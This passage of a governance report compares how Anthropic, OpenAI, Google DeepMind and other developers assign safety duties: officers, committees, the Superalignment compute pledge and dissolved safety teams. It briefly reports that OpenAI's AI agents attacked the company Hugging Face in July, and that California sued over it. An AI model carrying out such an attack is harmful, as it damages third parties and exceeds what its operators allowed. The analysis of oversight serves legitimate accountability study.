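Co-founder Sam McCandlish was both RSO and chief technology officer during the policy's first year. In October 2024 he handed the RSO post to another co-founder, Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer. AI Productivity, a website that reviews AI products, noted at the time that McCandlish stayed on as chief technology officer. Anthropic also advertised for a Head of Responsible Scaling, which suggests it thought the work needed someone without another large job.

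Version 2.0 of the policy, introduced when Kaplan succeeded McCandlish as RSO, expanded the RSO's duties and required formal reports on models' capabilities and safeguards. It also added internal criticism and outside expert advice to the assessments. Because the officer and the duties changed together, the record can't show whether Kaplan and McCandlish would have interpreted the same rule differently.

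When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, Kaplan defended the change to *Time*, saying that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*). If he was still the RSO, he and Amodei would have proposed the rewrite.

It is unclear who held the role in December 2026. No public handover from Kaplan is known, so he may well still hold it. When thezvi described who must approve big advances under the new policy, he wrote "CSO" where the policy has "RSO", which may be a slip or may reflect Kaplan's two titles. But in early November, McCandlish replied for Anthropic to an outside review of how fast its research was going. In the post that ETV Bharat reprinted, he wrote that he leads "much of our safety work", but did not call himself the RSO, and he promised a report on where the company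 stands against its policy.

Both men are still senior figures at Anthropic, so the uncertainty probably matters little inside the company. But outsiders can't judge whether the RSO, the most specific duty-holder in Anthropic's policy, has a conflict of interest unless they know who holds the title.

### Who checks the officer

Since the RSO both interprets and applies the policy, Anthropic needs other people who can notice the officer's own mistakes.

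Staff have the most direct route, because they can take a complaint past the RSO. If it concerns the RSO's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, document its findings and protect the person who reported from retaliation. It must also tell the board promptly, without waiting for the quarterly update, about any confirmed breach that creates a material safety risk. In February 2026 Anthropic also gave employees a way to make informal inquiries about possible violations, which should help those who aren't sure enough to accuse anyone.

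The RSO and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, approve Risk Reports together, so a serious complaint about the RSO's judgement is often a complaint about Amodei's too. Complaints about the RSO must go to a board member, but the rule does not exclude Amodei, who sits on the board, or his sister Daniela, who chairs it. Anthropic could close this gap by sending these complaints to a director who isn't an executive. The board already has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). The policy gives this committee no role.

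Outsiders also provide a check, through the yearly procedural review and the powers that the LTBT gained in version 3.2. The trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, can request an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, in public or in private. Anthropic must also brief them regularly on model training, test results, safeguards and risk analyses.

These powers matter most when the RSO's reading of the policy is open to question. Anthropic must carry out a full outside review if a Risk Report is significantly redacted and covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. The company's November finding on this threshold, which Zinner quotes, was not based on any current model, so the RSO could defend either answer on whether the next Risk Report covers a model that crosses it. The threshold itself comes with a looser promise of outside review, but the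 trustees can demand the full review without waiting for the RSO to decide.

Reviewers see nearly everything and may publish criticism of Anthropic's conduct as long as they don't reveal confidential information. But Anthropic sends them the report within a week of giving it to the board and the LTBT and asks for their comments within 30 days, so a model could be in use for a month before they finish.

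The LTBT's strength also depends on its trustees and the company's rules. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who comes from global health, and Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, had joined. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, regards the LTBT as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. He also reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule it. If he is right, an RSO who is also a founder could join the other founders and the employees in overriding one of the main checks on the RSO.

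### The lapses of 2024

Anthropic's review of the policy's first year gives the only detailed evidence of how well the arrangement works. The late tests and the missing techniques were two of the four lapses it disclosed, all from the period when McCandlish was the RSO:

| What happened | What Anthropic did about it |
|---|---|
| Staff finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline | Clarified the deadline and extended it to six months |
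| Staff replaced the placeholder tests of autonomy, although one reading of the policy required an amendment first | Removed the ambiguity |
| Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities | Began tracking such gaps systematically |
| Tests in one area were not designed to show a safety margin for a sixfold scale-up | Noted in the new policy that its methods could not measure this reliably |

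Three of the four remedies involved changing the policy, so the officer in charge of following it also had a hand in rewriting the parts that staff had not followed. Those changes may have been justified, because a rule that requires a measurement nobody can make should be changed.

Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexible rules and a better process for tracking compliance. The lapses suggest that it needed two kinds of tracking. Checking dates would have revealed the late tests, and the yearly procedural review should catch that sort of failure. The missing techniques were harder to spot because a reviewer would have to understand how the tests should work. Anthropic's own staff had recorded the missing techniques in an internal report. An RSO depends on staff being candid in this way, and a procedural reviewer who checked only that the report existed would have missed the problem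 it described.

Having a named officer may at least have helped Anthropic admit these lapses, since someone was responsible for checking whether staff had followed the policy. Many companies with vaguer frameworks have published nothing comparable, but that does not show they had fewer lapses.

### If the RSO resigned during a release decision

Suppose Anthropic plans to release a new model on a Tuesday. The experts have concluded that it is safe enough, but one biological test gave a strange result, and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) has asked them over lunch to run it again. The Friday before the release, the RSO resigns for family reasons. The four tests give mixed results.

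The post still exists, but it has no named holder. Anthropic could fill it within an hour because it needs nobody's approval and doesn't have to hold a search. That speed is useful if the post would otherwise stay empty, but it is a weakness if the launch date determines who gets the job.

A new Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) would have the same right to refuse a release as the previous one, but would find it harder to use. Someone appointed days before a release, perhaps by the person who wants to launch, would have to delay it based on a file they had barely read. If the chief executive went ahead without an RSO, he would break the policy on its plain reading, though he could argue that approval is impossible when nobody holds the post.

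The single-officer arrangement does well on staff and computing power, because the experts are still in place and can repeat the test over the weekend. But the request was never written down, so the new Responsible Scaling Officer will learn of it only if one of the experts mentions it. The officer may also have another executive job, and Anthropic does not guarantee a minimum time for reading an assessment.

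**Would someone notice?** The chief executive and the experts would. An employee who thought the approval was rushed could report it to an executive other than the RSO. The board and the LTBT might hear only later, because Anthropic sends them its decisions with the Risk Reports, which do not accompany every release. If the LTBT asked for an outside review, the model would probably be public before the reviewers finished. The yearly procedural review could reveal a missing signature, but would be much less likely to reveal that the new RSO had signed without understanding the test results.

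Anthropic could, with little effort, fix most of the problems caused by a vacancy in the post of Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). It could name a deputy who attends the same meetings as the RSO, hold any release that needs the RSO's approval until a successor has read the assessment, and tell the Long-Term Benefit Trust within a day or so when the post falls vacant. A deputy would help the most, since they would probably have heard the RSO's informal discussions too.

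## Duties given to committees, as at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

A duty given to a committee is less disrupted by a resignation than one given to a single officer, because the remaining members still know what the group discussed. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both rely on committees, but neither gives a named committee the power to stop a model. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can only advise. Google DeepMind requires approval from a governance body but doesn't commit to a particular one.

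### How OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group works

Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the SAG's members and chair. Members serve for one year and can be reappointed. The chair, a role that OpenAI expects to rotate, makes any final decisions the group needs. OpenAI describes the members only as leaders from different parts of the company. It sets no minimum number of members, no quorum and no list of posts that come with a seat.

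One-year terms bring in new people, which OpenAI says it wants. They also let a chief executive who finds a member too cautious wait a few months for the term to end and appoint somebody else, instead of removing the member.

The SAG works from two kinds of report. One, the Capabilities Report, contains the results of automated tests, with notes on anything that affects how to interpret them. The SAG may conclude from it that the model has crossed a capability threshold, that it hasn't, or that it needs a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts.

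The Safeguards Report describes the ways a model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, how well those protections work, and how much risk remains. The SAG can approve the release, ask for more tests or protections, or propose a more limited release. OpenAI wants the SAG's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

The SAG's recommendation goes to the chief executive or his designate. OpenAI says that leadership "can approve or reject these recommendations" and "can also make decisions without the SAG's participation". The SAG "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", so it cannot hold up a release by failing to finish its work.

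It is normal for a chief executive to reject advice, and at OpenAI there should be a record when he does. The company promises to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation. A chief executive who overruled the SAG would know that his staff could find out. If he decided without consulting it, they would have no recommendation to request.

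The rule against filibusters is reasonable, because without it a SAG that had lost half its members in a reorganization could stop every release even if no one had judged a model dangerous. But the rule gives OpenAI the opposite default from Anthropic, where an empty Responsible Scaling Officer post arguably blocks a release. OpenAI could release a model even if the SAG had no members.

The SAG decides a few things itself. It approves OpenAI's threat models, which describe how a model could lead to a catastrophe and form the basis for the thresholds. It can order a deep dive or ask for an independent expert's opinion. It also makes the final decision on whether the framework covers a borderline model. A model outside the framework needs no reports, so a SAG with less cautious members could reduce testing without any change to the framework's text.

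Amendments to the framework follow the same process as releases, in which the SAG reviews a proposal and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides. Anthropic's board must approve an amendment, whereas OpenAI's board "may reverse a decision" but must intervene to do so. On paper, OpenAI's chief executive could abolish the SAG by amending the framework after seeking the SAG's recommendation.

The rewrite that OpenAI announced in August may change these rules. Most of the framework dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). When OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level, it still linked to the announcement of the April 2025 version. OpenAI's November account of its process is already looser than that version, since it leaves the SAG's involvement open.

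### The people who supply the committee

In the 2023 version of its framework, OpenAI made the Preparedness team responsible for doing the technical work and reporting regularly to the SAG. The 2025 version does not assign anyone in particular to write the reports that the SAG reviews. OpenAI writes that "we compile" the Safeguards Report, and it does not identify who prepares the Capabilities Report.

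The 2025 wording lets the company move evaluators around without contradicting its own framework, but it makes it harder for the SAG to follow up on a missing report. Under the 2023 wording, a chair who received no report knew which team to call. Now the chair would have to notice that a report was due and then work out who was supposed to have written it.

The SAG oversees the framework "in partnership with the safety organization leader", but since July 2026 it has been less clear who that leader is. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told staff that month that he was leaving. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), which relays a report by *Wired*, describes a memo from Mark Chen, the chief research officer, announcing that all the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, the head of alignment, became vice president of research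 and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams before, became interim head of safety systems under her.

Glaese fits the phrase "safety organization leader" better than Jain does because she runs all the safety teams. But she also has research responsibilities, so the person who oversees the framework with the SAG may now also be responsible for some of the research that the framework restricts.

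OpenAI sees this as an improvement. Chen said that safety work should be integrated with model development and have "an earlier and more direct role" in launch decisions. He also argued in the memo that faster training and shorter release cycles had made safety work harder to coordinate.

There is some evidence for OpenAI's view. In August the company halted a good deal of work related to Astra until it met a tougher security standard. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Glaese telling reporters that people were "unable to proceed with their workloads" until the work complied. As a vice president with authority over both researchers and safety staff, Glaese can enforce such an order, which an advisory committee can't do, but the order depends on her continuing to want it.

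### The Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI published a second, shorter framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on May 28, 2026, to meet its legal duties in California and under the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new framework applies parts of that approach to specific legal requirements.

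The new document is broader than the Preparedness Framework in one respect. It covers "harmful manipulation", including election interference, whereas OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework in 2025. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory, sets no detailed risk tiers for it, and expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on testing before release.

The new framework is also more specific about people. Seven holders can propose an update to it:

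- the Safety Advisory Group
- the Head of Safety Systems
- the Head of Preparedness
- the Chief Information Security Officer
- the Chief Compliance Officer
- the General Counsel
- executive leadership

OpenAI's legal department runs the update process and decides which updates are necessary. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited "for oversight". OpenAI must publish these changes, with its reasons, within 30 days. A material change could therefore be in force for almost a month before the public sees it, whereas Anthropic must publish a new version of its policy by the day it takes effect.

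Heidecke left six weeks after OpenAI published this list, so the Head of Safety Systems' right to propose updates is a useful test of how a reorganization affects a duty. Jain is the last person known to have held the post, and she probably still held it in December 2026, since no permanent successor is publicly known. However, Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* describes Heidecke's role as replaced by Glaese's new one. Both accounts could be true if Jain inherited the title and Glaese much of the authority, which is how the reporting lines look from outside.

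If Jain wanted to add detailed tiers for manipulation, which would mean new tests before every major release, she could propose them, as Heidecke could have. But she would be doing so as an interim appointee, and the researchers whose releases might slip could complain to her manager. She might still go ahead, and Glaese might well back her. If neither of them acted, the general counsel or the head of preparedness could make the same proposal. Engadget reports that OpenAI still had a head of preparedness in July, hired earlier in the year.

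Spreading the right to propose updates across seven holders protects it better than any rule about vacancies would. Three of them (the general counsel and the heads of compliance and information security) work outside the safety teams, so merging safety into research did not affect their posts. None of the seven has a duty to propose updates, although OpenAI does commit to reassessing the framework at least once a year. Holding this right does not give them a vote on releases either. For release decisions, OpenAI refers readers back to the Preparedness Framework and its rule against filibusters.

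The document's other duties fall to companies. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's SB 53 for covered models in the United States. OpenAI Ireland Limited is the official provider of OpenAI's most capable models in the EU and is responsible for complying with the Code of Practice. Its directors oversee the risks for EU purposes. Because these duties belong to companies, they would survive any change of staff. But the Irish directors presumably depend on colleagues in San Francisco to tell them how a model was tested, and no clause in the document guarantees that those colleagues will still be there.

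California has since sued OpenAI but neither of these companies. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (November 2026) names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The state alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies before its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards since the attack. The suit relies on general unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so the division of duties in OpenAI's document did not limit whom the state could name.

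### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind has never tied its framework firmly to a particular committee. In the February 2025 version, it promised that "appropriate corporate governance bodies" would review and approve its response when a model came close to a dangerous capability. It listed its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council as examples. It also expected the AGI Safety Council to periodically review how staff were applying the framework.

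By December 2025, the passages METR collected from the framework named no council. It is unclear whether all three councils still meet. Even under the earlier version, Google DeepMind could have closed one without breaking its word, because the words "such as" made the councils only examples of who might do the work. Only the AGI Safety Council's periodic reviews would have lapsed.

On paper, Google DeepMind's committee is still more powerful than OpenAI's. Before a model that has reached one of the framework's thresholds goes on general release, the committee must find the safety case (the written argument that the risk is acceptable) adequate. OpenAI's chief executive can release a model against the SAG's advice without breaching OpenAI's framework.

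The value of the power to approve safety cases depends on who holds it. Suppose a council of senior scientists held it, and Google then merged that council into a product review board. The new board would inherit that power, though its members might know much less about biological weapons. An employee who objected to the merger could not cite any sentence in the framework that it violated.

### Whom eight frameworks name

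Other developers fall between these two approaches. Microsoft leaves the final decision to the executives who run its AI governance programme, or to their delegates. Amazon's evaluators report any model that crosses a threshold to a senior vice president, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers, and senior leaders must approve the safeguards before release. Meta refers to a leadership team that can approve a model or demand more work on it, but does not identify the members. At NVIDIA, a business unit's leader signs off on fairly risky models, and an independent committee, such as the company's AI ethics committee, signs off on the riskiest. xAI planned to appoint "risk owners" for particular dangers.

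| Company and date of text | Test | Recommend | Decide | Oversee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Team: unnamed experts | Team: the same experts | Officers: chief executive and RSO | Committees: board and Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Company | Committee: SAG | Officer: chief executive or designate | Committee: Safety and Security Committee |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Company | Nobody | Committee: unnamed governance body | Committee: unnamed governance bodies |
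| Microsoft, February 2025 | Company | Nobody | Officers: executives for AI governance, or delegates | Committee: board |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Team: evaluators | Team: developers | Officers: senior leaders | Company |
| Meta, February 2025 | Company | Team: research and product staff | Committee: unnamed leadership team | Nobody |
| NVIDIA, 2025 | Team: engineers | Nobody | Officer or committee, depending on risk | Nobody |
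| xAI, August 2025 | Company | Officers: "risk owners" | Nobody | Nobody |

"Company" here means that the text refers only to "we" or to a company-wide process. The last five rows come from 2025 texts. California has since required large developers to publish frameworks, so some of these companies may now name more people.

The companies are least likely to name who is responsible for testing, which is unfortunate because testing depends more than any other task on the particular people doing it. They are more likely to name who makes decisions, since it is easy to assign sign-off to a senior executive. But an executive who approves a release without good test results is relying mostly on the company's optimism about the model.

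### Do committees last longer than teams?

Committees may survive reorganizations better than teams do, and the record at OpenAI gives this idea some support. The company's 2023 framework gave the Preparedness team its job and listed other teams that were to help, including Superalignment, which OpenAI dissolved the following year. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which was to receive the Preparedness team's reports, is still part of the framework, and in October 2026 it was still prominent enough for three researchers to address a letter to it. This is one committee at one company, but the result is not surprising, because a committee needs no budget, its members have other jobs, and closing it saves almost nothing.

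A reorganization can abolish a SAG member's post without formally removing them from the group, because the chief executive appoints members individually. But OpenAI describes the SAG as a group of leaders, and a member who no longer leads anything has fewer staff to ask and less reason to know what is happening.

A reorganization can do more damage when committee seats belong to posts. Larkfield, the invented developer, has a committee made up of its heads of safety, security and product. If it moved safety and security into the product division and abolished both posts, the committee would still exist, but the head of product would be its only member.

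The advice of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) binds nobody, but it can still be useful if the person who ignores it has to explain why. OpenAI has promised to publish its reasoning for major releases, and its board can demand information and reverse a decision. A written warning from the SAG would be awkward for a chief executive who released the model anyway if it later caused harm. This gives the SAG some influence, as long as it receives the relevant reports and its members feel free to write the warning.

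In October, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, wrote to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the board, the Safety and Security Committee and another advisory council. They warned that their dismissal could discourage staff from speaking openly about risks. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports OpenAI's reply that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with raising concerns. Outsiders cannot check either account. The SAG could do little about the complaint beyond making a recommendation to leadership, and OpenAI's research leaders had already said that they stood by the dismissals.

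Committees last longer than teams, mainly because they can continue while doing little. When a company dissolves a team, the team's tests stop, and sooner or later someone asks for the results. A committee can cut its meetings from weekly to twice a year, or see half of what it used to see, and still look the same on an organization chart.

OpenAI could make its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) harder to bypass without giving it a veto. It could promise to wait up to ten working days for the SAG's written advice before each covered release. After that, leadership could go ahead without the advice, so a committee that was short of members or deadlocked could not block a release for long. The chief executive would keep the final decision. Because a missing report would delay a launch, someone would probably ask who was responsible for writing it.

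## Pledges tied to a team that was dissolved

In July 2023, before any developer had published a frontier safety framework, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to lead research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised the effort a fifth of its computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team ten months later.

OpenAI made this pledge in a public announcement, outside the Preparedness Framework, so the framework's rules on amendments, reports and oversight did not cover it. But the pledge was more specific than most of what frameworks contain, because it included a number, a time period and two named people in charge.

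### What OpenAI promised

The announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), contains two versions of the pledge. Near the top, OpenAI wrote that it was starting a team under Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem the team was meant to solve. It described the team as its main bet in basic research and expected many other teams to contribute.

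Someone who read only the opening could reasonably think the computing power was pledged to the team. The longer version commits it to work on the problem, regardless of who does that work. The difference mattered little while the team existed.

The amount is less clear still. "Secured to date" could fix the total in July 2023, or it could mean a share of whatever OpenAI had secured at any later point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could supply 100 million chip-hours a year (a chip-hour is one chip running for an hour), and that its capacity then tripled every year. The table gives the amounts owed under three readings, in millions of chip-hours:

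| Year | OpenAI's total capacity | 5% a year of 2023 capacity | 20% a year of 2023 capacity | 20% of each year's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | 100 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| 2024–25 | 300 | 5 | 20 | 60 |
| 2025–26 | 900 | 5 | 20 | 180 |
| 2026–27 | 2,700 | 5 | 20 | 540 |
| Four years | 4,000 | 20 | 80 | 800 |

The pledge is forty times as large on the most generous reading as on the least generous. "To date" normally means up to now, which favours a fixed total, and OpenAI later described the pledge as covering the resources it "had secured". But on these numbers, a fixed total would be 0.5% to 2% of the company's computing power over the four years, much less than most people would expect on hearing "20%".

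The team apparently didn't know which reading was right. According to a source in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), nobody had set a clear method for calculating the share. It could have been 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1% or 2% a year for the first three years and the bulk in the fourth. Without knowing how much it was owed, the team would have found it hard to argue that it had received too little.

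### What the team received

About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI set the team's budget quarterly, as it did for other teams, and leadership routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between budgets. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

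These sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or equity. But Leike made a similar complaint under his own name when he resigned, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The team did publish research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one of the sources said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

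A shortage doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its pledge. On the invented numbers, a team that existed for ten months would have been due about 4 million chip-hours at 5% a year, and less than 1 million if OpenAI had planned to provide most of the total in the last year. Both are far below 20% of capacity. Still, if OpenAI intended to provide the compute later, it could have told the team so. The repeated refusals suggest that nobody was managing the compute budget with the pledge in mind.

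The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when the board briefly fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the firing and never returned to work after Altman was reinstated. One source said the team had been short of computing power from the start.

Other reports said Sutskever led the team remotely during those months, but Kahn's sources said he had no access to its work. They also said he was the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments about computing power. If they are right, one of the pledge's two named leaders was absent for about half a year while still officially in the job, and an outsider checking only that the pledge had named leaders would have missed it.

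Sutskever formally left in May 2024, and Leike resigned days later. OpenAI then told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and would reassign them. Goldman and Kahn (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that the company would fold the team into its broader research. By the sources' account, the pledge had failed on staff and compute well before this reorganization, so closing the team mainly removed the people best placed to complain.

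### How OpenAI described the pledge afterwards

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded by thanking Leike and said they wanted closer testing of models in development and less emphasis on theoretical work about future ones. They did not mention any change to the 20%.

In July 2024, five members of the US Senate (2024) asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour its commitment on computing power and, if not, what share it was spending on safety research. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, answered that the company would continue to uphold it. OpenAI added that it had always meant the commitment to cover safety work across the company, not just one team. Altman then repeated this in a post reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*, promising at least 20% of its computing power for "safety efforts across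 the entire company".

OpenAI is right that it never promised the whole amount to one team, since the longer version of the pledge plainly involves others. But its reply also gave the pledge a broader purpose than the 2023 text supports. The original pledge was for aligning superintelligence, and in the same announcement OpenAI described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT.

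Suppose a company already uses 12% of its computing power to make its current products safe. A pledge of 20% to superintelligence alignment would require it to set aside another 20%, while a pledge of 20% to safety in general would require only 8% more. OpenAI may sincerely believe that work on current models is the best preparation for later ones, and many researchers would agree. But Altman introduced the broader pledge with the words "as we said last july", so a reader without the original to compare would not have known that it had changed.

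A framework's amendment rules would have offered some protection here. A company that makes a pledge on a web page can dissolve the team, keep the pledged number, and change what it covers without announcing that the promise has ended or shrunk.

The four years run until July 2027, so the pledge was still open in December 2026. On the narrowest reading, OpenAI may well have met it already. In the invented example, the entire four-year amount is 0.7% of the final year's capacity, which a company with several alignment teams could use in its ordinary work. But OpenAI is not known to have published a running total, and it has not publicly named a successor to Leike to oversee the 20%. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) relays a *Wired* report that the groups overseeing alignment for OpenAI's strongest models were in a "messy reorganization" in August.

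### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

OpenAI has since closed two other teams whose work related to safety, but neither is known to have been tied to a published commitment as specific as the 20% pledge.

According to Quartz, OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised the company on how prepared the world was for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at roughly human level. Its head, Miles Brundage, announced in October 2024 that he was leaving and that the team was closing. He said neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI. The team's economists moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and Fortune (2024) quotes Brundage saying the company was distributing the rest "among other teams".

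OpenAI had created the Mission Alignment team a month earlier. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes the team's purpose as promoting the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In February 2026, OpenAI moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". According to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, a spokesperson said the team was a support function that had explained the mission to staff and the public, and that this work was now done throughout the company.

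If that is all the team did, its closure probably did little harm, because a company can explain its mission without a seven-person team. However, Data Phoenix adds that the team was also supposed to ensure that OpenAI's internal operations were consistent with the mission. That task is much harder to spread across a company, because employees busy with their own launches are unlikely to tell another department that it is drifting from the mission. Achiam might have monitored this as chief futurist, but Axios reports that he had left by August.

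The four tests give these results for the period after each team closed:

| Test | Superalignment | AGI Readiness | Mission Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named holder | None announced | The chief economist for economics, nobody known for the rest | The whole company |
| Same decision right | The team never controlled its share of computing power | The team only advised | None known before or after |
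| Staff and compute | About 25 people reassigned, spending unpublished | Economists kept together, the others spread out | Seven people reassigned |
| Someone who would notice | Senators and reporters, without figures to check | Former members | Employees, perhaps |

The answers on decision rights partly explain the others. None of these teams is known to have had the authority to delay a model, so OpenAI could close one and still launch a model days later.

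Outsiders could be sure that these teams had closed, but the status of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which had a role in the company's framework, is less clear. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, while OpenAI says that it still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

All of these teams belonged to OpenAI, which may reorganize its safety staff more often than other companies do. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, places the July 2026 changes in "a long line" of departures and closures there. Microsoft also laid off its ethics and society team, in March 2023. It kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets the company's rules for AI, but its product teams lost the people who had helped to apply those rules.

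### Work that continued under another manager

One group in AGI Readiness continued its work after the team was dissolved. The economic researchers had been a sub-team under Pamela Mishkin, and ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI* reports that they moved together to Chatterji, the chief economist. They still had a named manager, and his position may even have given them more influence. Some Superalignment researchers may also have continued their projects elsewhere in the company, but their reassignment alone does not show whether they did.

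The economists on AGI Readiness could move under OpenAI's chief economist, but the team's other members had no obvious place to go. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on policy questions including tests for dangerous capabilities, testified about the closure in court in May 2026. According to the Piedmont Exedra, members could look for other jobs inside OpenAI, but she saw no openings for the work she wanted to do, and she left. She thought the company would struggle to achieve its mission without that kind of work. Nobody is known to have taken over the team's job of advising the company on whether it was ready for AGI.

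## OpenAI's Preparedness team and its framework, 2023 to 2026

Unlike Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment, OpenAI's Preparedness team had duties listed in the company's frontier safety framework. In 2023, ahead of a summit on AI safety in Britain, OpenAI announced "a dedicated team" to drive its work on catastrophic risks. The first version of the framework followed in December, and the team was responsible for most of the practical work in it.

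The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team in July 2026, which the company denies. Disbanding the team would matter for how well OpenAI tests its models, but it would not have broken the framework, because OpenAI had removed the team's duties from the text more than a year earlier.

### The team's duties in 2023 and 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) lists nine fairly distinct duties for the team. The table compares each with the closest passage in version 2, from April 2025.

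| The team's duty in December 2023 | Nearest passage in April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Design and run the tests | "Our team" develops or adopts tests, with no team named |
| Keep a scorecard of the current risk in each category | A Capabilities Report on each covered model, with no author named |
| Report every month to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), leadership and the board | None |
| Forecast when risks will rise and give early warning | References to "our forecasts" |
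| Watch for kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet | "We" periodically review a list of research categories, and the SAG receives the results |
| Argue for changes to the framework, as other teams also could | The SAG reviews proposals, with nobody named to make them |
| Ask the SAG for an urgent review | "We" can ask |
| Manage safety drills | Drills have low priority |
| Help to arrange outside audits | Outside tests, if OpenAI judges that a release warrants them |

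The monthly report was probably the most useful of these duties for surviving a reorganization. It went to three groups of readers, so if the team had stopped working, somebody should have noticed within weeks that the report was missing. Under version 2, a report is due only when OpenAI has a model to release, or at a checkpoint during training if the company's forecasts justify one, so nobody expects a report at other times.

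In 2023 OpenAI promised to test models before, during and after training, including whenever the effective computing power behind a model had more than doubled. Since 2025, early testing has depended on forecasts that no particular person has to make.

The directors also lost a little, because they no longer receive documents without asking. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) now gets "visibility into processes" and can demand reports, but its members must first know that there is something to ask about.

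Some of the changes were improvements. In version 2, OpenAI made the chief executive, or someone he designates, responsible for funding the framework's work, a duty nobody had in 2023. The company also had a reason to move away from regular reports. It was releasing models much more often and wanted automated tests that could keep up, and a long monthly document might well have described outdated models.

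OpenAI's change log for version 2 listed twelve changes, including the lower priority for safety drills, and described the new governance rules as a clarification. It didn't mention the end of the monthly report or the disappearance of the Preparedness team from the text, so outsiders could easily have missed what happened to the team. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained at the time about a different omission, that OpenAI had dropped its promise to test versions of its models that it had specially trained for dangerous tasks. He accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", although he was happy overall to see an update.

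### Who ran the team

Aleksander Madry, a professor at MIT, was the Preparedness team's first head. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning without announcing it publicly, days before senators wrote to Altman about safety. The newsletter Obsolete, which reported much of this history, quotes a former senior employee who thought Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". Joaquin Quiñonero Candela replaced Madry, and Tejal Patwardhan managed the team day to day.

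Candela held the role for about eight months. In late March 2025 he joined a group working on healthcare, where he described himself as an intern, and he announced the move on April 14. OpenAI published version 2 of the framework the next day.

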